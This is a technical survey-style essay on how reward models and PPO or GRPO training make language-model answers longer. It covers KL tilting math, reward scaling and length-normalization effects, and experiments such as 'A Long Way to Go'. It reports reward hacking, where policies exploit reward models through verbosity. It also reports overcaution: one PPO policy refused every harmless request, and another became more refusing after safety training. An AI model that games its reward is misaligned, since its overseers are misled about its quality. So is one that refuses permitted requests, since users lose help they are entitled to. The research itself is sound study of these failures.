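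A single score can reduce or increase verbosity, because the judge may penalize padding or reward length even when no criterion mentions either.

### What a pairwise label loses

A rubric score implies a preference, since an answer that scores 11/13 is preferred to one that scores 10/13. But nobody can recover the criteria from the preference. As Xie and colleagues point out in their work on small verifiers, a pairwise verdict collapses all the criteria into one comparison. If a labeler chooses the padded answer, a Bradley-Terry model can fit that choice by rewarding either the cooling advice or the length, until it is trained on other pairs in which the two don't occur together.

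*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) estimates how much information is lost when criteria are collapsed into one overall judgment. With K equally weighted criteria, a comparison of overall quality carries roughly 1/K² as much information about one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, or about a hundredth for ten criteria. The analysis is informal, and its estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the learner already knows how much the other criteria contributed to the choice.

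Mu and colleagues encountered this loss at OpenAI when training with PPO. Annotators followed detailed instructions on how to rate answers to safety-related requests, and the researchers trained a preference reward model on the resulting comparisons. The first policy trained against it refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The comparisons included too few low-ranked refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model never learned that part of the instructions. The researchers had to fix the data before using it as a baseline.

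Criterion scores lose information too, because they cover only what somebody wrote down and are often coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each answer in a pair for helpfulness on a five-point scale and also chose between the two. They consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. Some of these preferences may reflect real differences in quality that were too small for the scale, and others a taste for length or style that a rubric would deliberately exclude.

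### What changes for the policy

PPO still receives one number for each answer. If a preference reward model happened to give the short and padded answers the same scores as the rubric, PPO would update the policy in exactly the same way. Bhattarai and colleagues write the difference between two rubric rewards as

$$r(y_a) - r(y_b) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\big[z_j(y_a) - z_j(y_b)\big]$$

where α_j is criterion j's share of the total weight and z_j is the answer's score on it, from 0 to 1. For the padded and short answers this comes to 3/13 − 2/13 = 1/13. The developer has therefore fixed the rate at which a missing item trades against padding before training begins. A preference reward model also contains such a rate, but it comes from the data and nobody chose it.

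If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL coefficient β is 0.1, a reward difference of 1/13 leads the ideal policy to produce the padded answer about 2.2 times as often as the short one.

Scoring items separately also averages out some of the verifier's errors. If its errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total error shrinks by a factor of (Σw)²/Σw², which is 3.6 for weights of 5, 3, 3 and 2. Bhattarai and colleagues caution that errors shared by all the criteria do not cancel. If a verifier scored long answers too generously on every item, averaging would not remove that length bias from the reward.

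The breakdown by criterion is mainly useful to the people running the training. They can record how often answers meet each criterion, and if answers fail "no irrelevant material" more often while the total reward rises, they can increase that criterion's weight. The score from a preference reward model has no criterion weights to adjust.

### Mixed forms

Many reward designs combine named criteria with learned preferences, for example by training a network on ratings of named attributes. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then trained a reward model to predict all five ratings by regression. The attributes have names, as in a rubric, but the network learns from examples what each rating means. A developer then has to combine the five predictions into one reward and could give verbosity a negative weight.

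Wang and colleagues compared this approach with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and answers. On the original RewardBench, the five-attribute model scored 92.4 and a model that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0. The best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch, which also used the strength of each preference, scored 92.7. Starting Bradley-Terry training from the helpfulness model raised the score to 93.7, so the two methods seem to learn partly different things. Models trained to write out an annotator's justification before choosing scored 88.1, while models trained only on the choice scored 90.0.

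Mu and colleagues added the two kinds of reward together:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{preference}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Most of the φ_i are a verifier's estimates of the probability that a statement such as "the response is judgmental" is true. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total ranked a set of example answers as their policy required, then trained with PPO. In a human evaluation, the resulting model avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and avoided refusing harmless requests 97.0% of the time. The model trained on repaired human preference data scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. These results don't show the effect on length. Any length bias in the preference part of such a sum remains unless one of the rules offsets it.

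A model can also infer rubrics from preference pairs. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a prompt and two answers, told it which answer was preferred, and had it write criteria that would explain the choice. They kept a rubric only if the model picked the preferred answer when applying it to the same pair. A judge trained on these rubrics beat the best reward model of similar size by an average of 6.8 points across several benchmarks.

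This filter checks that a rubric agrees with the label, but not that it gives the right reason for the choice. Some of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose chosen answers are longer on average, so a criterion such as "covers the topic thoroughly" could pass the filter when length was the real reason. Inferred rubrics can also contain redundant and overlapping criteria, which *CDRRM* (2026) reports were common with earlier methods. In a weighted sum, two versions of the same 3-point presence criterion are worth 6 points, which makes it easier for a padded answer to win.

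In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) used rubric scores to build preference pairs. They scored answers to Chinese legal questions for style, legal content and reasoning, and the reasoning rubric included a criterion against unnecessary repetition. Because different answers often received the same rubric score, they built pairs only from answers whose scores differed, then trained a Bradley-Terry model for each dimension. They used the rubrics and the Bradley-Terry models separately to pick the best of five candidate answers. For legal content, the Bradley-Terry model's picks scored 66.3 and the rubric's picks scored 60.3. For reasoning, the scores were 50.5 and 47.8.

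Part of that advantage may come from the pretrained network rather than the rubric, since a general-purpose Skywork reward model reached 68.0 on legal content without training on these rubrics. With GRPO, the learned rewards also improved policies on all three dimensions. But converting to pairs discards the criterion scores, so a model trained on the pairs can still learn to favour length that merely accompanies good reasoning, even though the rubric penalized repetition.

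## How PPO turns a reward into longer answers

A reward model's preference for length affects readers only once a policy is trained on its rewards. How much longer the answers become depends on how steeply the reward rises with length, how much the policy's answers to the same prompt already vary in length, and how strong the KL penalty is. In a simple case, one formula relates the increase in length to these three factors.

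### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

The rule that the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) follows from rewriting PPO's objective. Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one. For a single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

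The denominator on the right does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting.

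Now suppose that the reward is a·L, where L is the answer's length in tokens, plus a part unrelated to length. Tilting then multiplies the probability of each length by exp(aL/β), apart from a constant. If the starting lengths follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, completing the square gives

$$e^{-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2s^2}}\cdot e^{\frac{aL}{\beta}}\;\propto\; e^{-\frac{(L-\mu-as^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2}}$$

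The new distribution is also normal, with the same spread, but its mean is higher by as²/β.

The choices of the annotators who picked the longer answer 60% of the time gave the reward a slope of 0.00405 per token. With a standard deviation of 50 tokens (a variance of 2,500) and β at 0.1, PPO raises the average length by 0.00405 × 2,500 / 0.1, or about 101 tokens. If answers averaged 200 tokens before training, they average 301 after it, and only about 2% of the original answers were longer than that.

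This shift takes very little KL divergence. Moving a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 tokens by 101 tokens produces a divergence of 101²/(2 × 50²), or about 2. The penalty for this lowers the reward by 0.2, while the extra length raises it by 0.4. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reports divergences of around 50 and 85 in two runs where a small summarization model had over-optimized its reward. A limit on total KL divergence can therefore leave plenty of room for longer answers.

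The shift is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation to 100 tokens would quadruple the shift to 405 tokens. The standard deviation must be measured among answers to the same prompt, because tilting reweights each prompt's answers separately. A dataset with both one-line and two-page answers may still have little variation in length within each prompt.

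### Where the formula breaks down

The size of the shift depends on how rare very long answers are, as well as on the standard deviation. The 101-token figure applies if lengths follow a normal distribution. Suppose instead that every token has a 2% chance of being the last. The standard deviation is again about 50 tokens, but each extra token makes an answer only 2% rarer, while tilting multiplies its weight by exp(0.0405), or 1.041. The weights therefore keep growing with length, and the ideal policy writes until it reaches the developer's length limit.

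The formula also assumes that the reward keeps rising at the same rate, which a real reward model's need not do.

Even if both assumptions hold, a PPO run may stop short of the ideal policy. Training makes a limited number of small, clipped updates, and developers often stop early or choose an intermediate version. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also proves that the reward rises extremely slowly under policy gradient methods if the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, however accurate the model is. In the example, length alone gives the scores a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the answers might lengthen slowly, and a short run could miss most of the 101 tokens.

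A PPO run can also make some answers longer than the reward favors. The same network answers every prompt, so updates that lengthen its answers to essay questions may also lengthen its answers to simple questions, such as one about eggs.

### Bounded rewards and saturation

The same tilting formula applies to a rubric reward, but the reward cannot rise above 1. Extra text raises the reward only if it meets more criteria or causes the verifier to mark more criteria as met by mistake.

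If a rubric has ten equally weighted presence criteria that each need about 25 tokens, the reward rises by 0.004 per token, almost the same slope as before, but stops rising at 250 tokens. With 40 such criteria, the slope is only 0.001, because each criterion is worth a fortieth of the total, but the reward keeps rising until 1,000 tokens. The table gives the increase in the ideal policy's mean length for each reward, starting from a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. Its values are calculated as if the rubric rewards rose smoothly instead of in steps.

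| β | Preference reward, no upper limit | 10-item rubric | 40-item rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 203 | 63 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,013 | 74 | 250 |

With the short rubric, answers grow by at most about 76 tokens however weak the penalty is, because all answers above 250 tokens have the same reward and tilting leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The long rubric produces the least growth under a strong penalty, but more than three times as much as the short rubric when β is 0.01. A bounded reward therefore limits length only if the policy can reach the length at which the reward stops rising.

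That point is less sharp in practice. The policy is not given the rubric, and rubrics differ between prompts, so the average reward may continue to rise slowly after many individual rubrics have flattened. Verifier errors can also keep it rising. Suppose an answer misses four of ten criteria, and another 100 tokens of vague text raise the chance that the verifier wrongly passes each missed criterion from 5% to 15%. The expected reward rises by 0.04, a slope of 0.0004 per token. That slope adds only 10 tokens to the mean length at a β of 0.1, but 100 tokens at 0.01. An absence criterion against irrelevant material would offset some or all of the slope if the verifier applied it reliably.

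Errors in scoring the best answers matter most, because the exponential gives those answers most of the weight. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a case in which rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, about 63% of the ideal policy's answers come from the top tenth by reward. A verifier that favours length only among nearly complete answers can therefore do more harm than one that favours it only among poor answers.

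They also point out that excellent and very good answers easily get the same rubric score. To break these ties, they have a language model compare the two highest-scoring answers and write criteria that separate them. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on general prompts, refining the rubrics with several diverse pairs of strong answers raised the model's win rate against Qwen3-8B from 31.3% to 39.7%. If the new criteria are mostly presence criteria, though, they also raise the length at which the reward stops increasing.

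A preference reward can have an upper limit too. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) subtracts a reference answer's score from the policy's score and applies the logistic function. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. In the 60% example, the first 100 extra tokens would raise this reward from 0.50 to 0.60, but going from 500 to 600 extra tokens would raise it only from 0.88 to 0.92.

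In one experiment, Gemma2-2B was trained using PPO with a very small β of 0.005, and average answer length was measured in characters on AlpacaEval. Training on the raw reward raised the average from 899 to 2,008, while training on the logistic version raised it to 1,207. The raw-reward policy won only 0.1% of length-controlled comparisons with the starting policy, so its answers had become much worse as well as longer. The logistic version won 70.8%.

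Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running mean did not help. The average length was 3,096, perhaps because the permitted range moved up as the policy's scores rose. Rescaling the reward to between 0 and 1, using its running minimum and maximum, gave an average length of 1,159. These limits also move, but rescaling probably shrinks the reward relative to the KL penalty.

### Unfinished answers

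Training code choices unrelated to the type of reward can also make a policy's answers longer or shorter. One such choice is how to score an answer that reaches the maximum length before the policy produces an end token, the marker that stops the text.

Huang and colleagues gave every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1 because their reward model had learned to score text only at the end token and couldn't score unfinished summaries meaningfully. They add that this rule encourages concise summaries, but it does so only if finished summaries score above −1. One finished summary from their supervised model scored −3.4, and a policy whose summaries scored that low would have received a higher reward for not finishing. With a rubric reward between 0 and 1, a finished summary always scores above −1. If the developer instead lets the verifier grade unfinished text, the policy can still get reward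 for text that runs to the length limit.

A policy may also write long answers because it never learned to stop. Developers often use the end token as padding to make the texts in a batch equally long. Supervised training ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end tokens. Huang and colleagues warn that models trained this way often continue without stopping, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the reward. They used a separate padding token, and their final policies learned to end their summaries.

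### Reward scaling and centring

Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β by ten. A β of 0.1 is therefore a weak penalty for a reward model whose scores range from −5 to 5 and a much stronger one for a rubric reward between 0 and 1. Two runs with the same β may produce answers of different lengths for this reason alone.

Some PPO code also rescales rewards within each batch, a step called whitening. Huang and colleagues found that it made summaries shorter and less often preferred, although summaries of similar length did about equally well with and without it. Their code suggests a possible cause. It subtracts the mean reward per token m, divides by the standard deviation s, then adds m back:

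$$r'_t=\frac{r_t-m}{s}+m=\frac{r_t}{s}+m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it acts as a penalty or a bonus for length. Suppose that every answer has 53 tokens, with a reward of 4.5 on the last token and zero on the others. Then m is 0.085 and s is 0.61, so each token lowers the total reward by about 0.05. Ten fewer tokens would raise the total by 0.5, compared with a final reward of about 7.3.

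Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt can change PPO's updates, even though it does not change the ideal policy. If the value model starts from the same weights with or without the constant, it has to learn the constant before the advantages match. Until then, a positive constant raises the advantage of every answer, good or bad. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by centring the scores so that reference summaries averaged zero and by starting the value model as a copy of the reward model.

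### The sign of the reward

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward's sign can itself change length. PPO usually estimates the advantage of token t with generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Here V is the value model's prediction, and λ, often 0.95, controls how much later rewards affect earlier tokens. At that value, the final reward counts fully toward the last token's advantage but only 8% toward that of a token 50 places earlier. These weights add up to about 20 in a long answer. If R is the final reward minus the last prediction, the average advantage over an answer of T tokens is therefore about 20R/T. With R at −0.5, that is −0.05 for 200 tokens and −0.025 for 400. Longer answers therefore have a lower average loss when R is negative and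 a higher one when R is positive.

One experiment used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. The answers grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. Every answer earned a reward of −0.5, so the growth cannot have come from a reward for length.

The explanation for the longer answers is less certain than the observation itself. PPO changes the probabilities of tokens in answers the policy has already written, rather than directly adjusting length to lower the loss. A more direct explanation is that a negative advantage makes the end token less likely where it appeared, so later answers tend to run past that point. The effect should fade as the value model learns to predict −0.5, because R then approaches zero.

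In another experiment, they trained the same model with PPO on eight problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. On a test set of 500 such problems, average length fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. The reward had no length term, although they selected a version of the model partly for its short answers. This result does not isolate the sign effect, because a reward for correctness may already have favoured shorter answers. Before training, the model's correct answers on that test set averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519, and with such a gap the tilting formula would predict shorter answers.

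If the reward's sign matters, it could distort a comparison of preference and rubric rewards. Centred preference scores are often negative early in training, while a rubric reward with only positive weights never is. PPO might then push answer lengths in opposite directions at first, even if both rewards ranked answers identically.

### KL charged per token

PPO code usually applies the KL penalty at each token and adds the reward at the last one, as Fu and colleagues do, so the penalty accumulates over the answer. If a policy's new tone creates a log-probability gap of 0.05 per token from the reference model, then at a β of 0.1 the penalty is 0.005 per token. This is more than the 0.00405 per token that length adds to the reward in the worked example.

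The ideal policy already accounts for the KL penalty, because its probabilities depend only on the starting policy and the reward. But when training has changed a real network's style throughout an answer, the penalty may be easier to reduce by shortening the answer.

Fatemi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a failed GRPO run on four unsolvable problems. All the answers in each group earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained. The model soon produced answers of fewer than 80 tokens, which they attribute to the lower penalty on short text. But something else must have changed the policy first, because a policy identical to its starting point has no KL divergence to reduce.

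### Length normalization in GRPO

Standard GRPO divides each answer's summed token loss by the answer's length, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies as a source of length bias. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer receives a push of −0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token answer receives −0.001. Training therefore discourages long bad answers less per token than short bad ones. Among good answers, it reinforces the short ones more per token.

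The same work found this division in five open-source implementations of PPO, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, although it is not in PPO's formula. Choosing PPO over GRPO therefore does not necessarily avoid the problem.

Dr. GRPO, a proposed correction to GRPO, removes both the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation. In a test on mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B and no KL penalty, answers grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. Under standard GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO curbed that growth and made incorrect answers much shorter. The test removed both divisions at once, so it does not show how much of the difference came from the division by length.

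Fatemi and colleagues dispute the explanation because a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. But they agree that negative advantages lead to longer answers and positive advantages to shorter ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected algorithm to check its comparison between training on only correct answers and training on only incorrect ones. The pattern in accuracy stayed the same, so the bias does not appear to explain every difference between the two kinds of training.

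Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters particularly for bounded rewards. Suppose that half the answers in a group meet all 40 criteria and the other half miss one. The rewards are 1 and 0.975, but GRPO turns them into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if they had been 1 and 0. If the longer answers are the ones that meet the last criterion, GRPO keeps reinforcing length at full strength until all the answers in a group earn the same reward.

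## What happens to length when PPO optimizes a preference model

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained policies with PPO against ordinary preference reward models and measured how much of the improvement came from longer answers. Its models are now old, but researchers working on length bias still cite it, and few later studies vary so many parts of the training process.

### Longer answers on three tasks

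Every policy began as a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, and the reward models learned from three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from the StackExchange sites, and the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, with prompts designed to make one better than the other.

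Singhal and colleagues ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.04, then sampled answers to 500 held-out prompts for each task.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Reward model's accuracy | Reward-length correlation | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 203 | 257 |
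| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 59 | 94 |

The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot inflate them. WebGPT has the weakest preference for length in its data but the strongest correlation in its reward model.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's scores for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the two scores stayed close together, which suggests that the model learned little from them. The preferred answer was longer in most of the pairs it scored confidently, and most of its confident mistakes were pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter. The reward model may therefore have learned to favour length from a small set of easy pairs. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

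Limits on answer length also affect these figures. During evaluation, generation stopped at 256 tokens, so the average of 257 on Stack means that practically every answer reached the limit. Answers would probably have been longer without it. On WebGPT, the limit during training was 156 tokens, yet the trained policy averaged 230 tokens in evaluation, longer than any answer scored during PPO training. The reward's preference for length may not explain all of that growth, because answers cut off at the limit don't train a policy to stop.

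### Non-length reward gain

When long answers score higher, a policy can raise its average reward by writing better answers or just by writing longer ones. Singhal and colleagues separate the two with a measure called non-length reward gain (NRG). They sort the answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide, find how much the average reward changed within each group, and average those changes:

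$$\mathrm{NRG}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left(\bar r_g^{\,\text{after}}-\bar r_g^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, counting those from before and after training, and n is the total number of answers.

Suppose that before PPO a policy writes 80 short answers that score 0.2 and 20 long ones that score 0.8, for an average of 0.32. After PPO it writes 20 short answers that score 0.25 and 80 long ones that score 0.85, for an average of 0.73. The average reward rises by 0.41, but the score within each group rises by only 0.05, so the non-length reward gain is 0.05, or 12% of the total. The other 0.36 comes from the policy writing 60 of the 100 answers long instead of short, when long answers already scored 0.6 higher.

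In the actual experiments, the non-length share was 2% on WebGPT (0.02 of a total gain of 0.82), 53% on Stack (0.48 of 0.89) and 27% on RLCD (0.25 of 0.94). WebGPT's share is smaller than the one in the example, but few of its answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths, which makes the comparison within groups less reliable. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL coefficient of 0.12, which kept the lengths closer together. WebGPT's non-length share rose to 15%, almost entirely because the total gain fell to 0.20 while the gain within groups stayed about the same, at 0.03.

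Stack's larger share does not necessarily mean that its policy learned more about quality. Its answers already averaged 203 tokens before PPO, so they had little room to grow. In the example, suppose that 80 of the 100 answers had been long from the start and PPO made all 100 long, with the same gain of 0.05 within the long group. The total reward would have risen by only 0.17, and the non-length share would have been 29% instead of 12%, although the policy had improved no more at a given length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical questions may also depend more on features other than length. Their results support this too, because the reward within groups rose far more on Stack than on WebGPT.

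The extra text may still be useful when the share is small. A longer answer may add information that would not fit in a short one, and the measure attributes all of that improvement to length. One WebGPT prompt asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, the policy answered in one line, choosing paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then continued for several more sentences about glass, cups, salt and sand. The longer answer was better, but much of it was unnecessary for someone who only wanted to know which mixture to choose.

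### A reward that measures only length

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length L, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a 100-token answer gets a reward of 0.64, a 156-token answer gets 1, and a 230-token answer gets 0.53. The formula therefore encourages only a moderate increase in length.

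AlpacaFarm, a system of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's language models, compared the policies. Each cell below gives the mean length in tokens and the percentage of comparisons won against the starting model.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 (50%) | 203 (50%) | 59 (50%) |
| PPO with the reward model | 230 (58%) | 257 (58%) | 94 (63%) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118 (56%) | 252 (59%) | 98 (64%) |
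| The same without a KL penalty | 167 (53%) | 248 (58%) | 163 (51%) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 141 (48%) | 249 (57%) | 117 (52%) |

On all three tasks, the policy trained with the length-only reward had a simulated win rate within two percentage points of the policy trained with the reward model. A rise in simulated win rate is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has taught a policy anything beyond length. The reward model may still have improved its policy in a different way, because the table compares each policy with the starting model, not with the other, and two policies can beat the same opponent equally often for different reasons.

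To produce these win rates on WebGPT and RLCD, length-only PPO must have changed what the answers contained as well as their length. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than PPO did on both tasks, yet won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped. The policy could easily reach the target length with repetitive text, but the starting model rarely writes such text, so the penalty pushes the policy towards more natural description.

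The lower win rates without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD fit this explanation. But on RLCD the answers averaged 163 tokens, well above the target of 120. An answer of that length scores 0.64, compared with 0.82 for one of 98 tokens, so the policy without the penalty may simply have trained badly.

The simulated annotators may be biased towards length, as AlpacaEval's judge seems to be. Such a bias could raise the win rates of both PPO policies and hide a difference between them. The results of choosing the longest of eight answers suggest that these annotators don't reward every kind of extra text. On Stack, however, that method won 57% of the time, almost as often as PPO, so a bias towards length could explain the entire improvement there. Only human readers, or a check of the answers' accuracy, could show whether the policy trained with the reward model was more useful than the one trained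 only on length.

### Changing PPO

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO that might stop answers from growing:

- **Stronger KL penalty.** They tripled the KL coefficient to 0.12. Larger values stopped the policy from learning.
- **Reward scaling.** They subtracted a running average from each reward and divided by a running standard deviation.
- **Length penalty.** They added (1 − len/N)σ to the reward, where N is roughly the starting model's average length and σ is the running standard deviation of the reward.
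- **Omitting long answers.** They replaced any answer more than 24 tokens longer than N with another answer from the same batch, so that PPO never reinforced it.

The table gives mean lengths, with win rates against standard PPO in parentheses. A dash means that the reward failed to improve during training.

| Training method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
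| Standard PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Reward scaling | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Omitting long answers | 127 (48%) | – | – |

On WebGPT, reward scaling and omitting long answers shortened the average answer by about 100 tokens, with no statistically significant loss in win rate. Even if the simulated annotators do favour length, they apparently valued nothing that those tokens added. This is some of the study's best evidence that PPO made answers more verbose as well as longer.

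On RLCD, by contrast, reward scaling and the length penalty shortened the answers but also lowered the win rate, so some of the extra text may have been useful. The stronger KL penalty did not shorten the answers.

In every run that worked, the answers were still longer than the starting model's and received less reward than standard PPO's. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward model was the main source of the problem.

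### Changing the reward model

They tested that conclusion by training new reward models in three ways. The first balanced the data by removing pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as it was rejected at each size of length difference. The second added 25% more pairs in which the rejected answer came from a different prompt, to train the reward model to check relevance. The third kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had been uncertain, about half of the total.

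| Reward model | Correlation with length (WebGPT / Stack / RLCD) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72 / 0.55 / 0.67 | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Balanced pairs | −0.13 / −0.09 / 0.62 | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Mismatched answers added | 0.35 / 0.37 / 0.43 | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Uncertain pairs only | 0.67 / 0.31 / 0.57 | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

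With a reward model trained on balanced Stack data, PPO shortened the policy's answers by 55 tokens, to an average of 148, and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. Only the reward model's training data differed from standard PPO, so this result is stronger evidence about why answers grew longer than the length-only run. On that task, whether PPO made answers longer or shorter depended on the preference pairs.

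Balancing did not work everywhere. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than chance, and the study gives no PPO result for that case. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed, perhaps because the reward model had learned other features that tend to accompany longer answers.

Adding mismatched answers reduced the correlation between reward and length on RLCD from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy's answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than with the standard reward model. Correlation measures how consistently the reward rises with length, while the tilting formula depends on how steeply it rises. A reward model's scores can become noisier without reducing the reward for each extra token.

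In the same study, Singhal and colleagues trained a preference model on judgments of harmlessness collected by Anthropic. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not make answers longer, though they eventually became strange in other ways. Singhal and colleagues point out that a short answer, such as a refusal, is often harmless. By contrast, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's combined data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found a strong positive correlation between length and reward across 4,000 answers. The quality that labelers judge evidently matters as much as their use of pairwise comparisons.

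Length can also increase without PPO. Training with DPO on the same three datasets raised average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

### PPO on dialogue summaries

Summaries are another useful test because readers expect them to be short. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (AAAI 2025), Zhou, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between summaries of conversations from the Dialogsum dataset. GPT-4 chose the longer summary in 61% of pairs, even though the criteria for a good summary were accuracy and conciseness.

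They trained an ordinary preference reward model on these pairs, along with a new kind that outputs text instead of a single score. The new model takes either answer from a pair and learns to output the chosen one, which means copying the answer if it is already the chosen one.

Each token in the policy's answer earns +1 until the answer first departs from the reward model's version. After that point, a token earns −1 if the reward model would have written a different token and 0 if it would have written the same one. PPO can use these scores separately or add them into one reward for the whole answer. The table gives average lengths, along with win rates against the starting model as judged by GPT-4.

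| Policy | Starting model | PPO, ordinary reward model | PPO, text-based model, summed score | PPO, text-based model, token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 147.3 | 162.2 (61%) | 145.3 (80%) | 149.2 (83%) |
| Llama2-7B | 146.7 | 164.1 (54%) | 144.2 (78%) | 145.0 (81%) |

With the ordinary reward model, summaries grew by 10% for the smaller policy and 12% for the larger one. The published table lists the larger policy's increase as 27.31, but the lengths in the table differ by 17.41. The longer summaries won only slightly more than half of their comparisons. With the text-based reward model, lengths stayed within about 2% of the starting point and win rates were much higher.

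Zhou and colleagues attribute this to more accurate feedback, since a reward model must learn finer distinctions to write out the preferred answer than to choose between two answers. The scoring rule may also explain it, because once a summary diverges from the reward model's version, further text can earn at most zero and often loses points. This discourages padding even if the model has learned nothing more about quality. Either way, PPO did not have to lengthen the summaries just because the chosen ones in the preference data were usually longer.

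The ordinary reward model failed differently when the preferences concerned safety. After PPO, Llama2-7B refused more requests, and its average usefulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also list both excessive redundancy and overly cautious answers as results of training too long against a flawed reward model. Verbosity is therefore one of several ways PPO can exploit a reward model's flaws, and some of the others make answers shorter.

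### Newer models

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. The clearest support from a recent PPO run comes from Fu and colleagues, who found that training on the raw reward more than doubled the length of Gemma2-2B's answers. The very weak KL penalty in that run helps explain why length increased so much more than it did for summaries.

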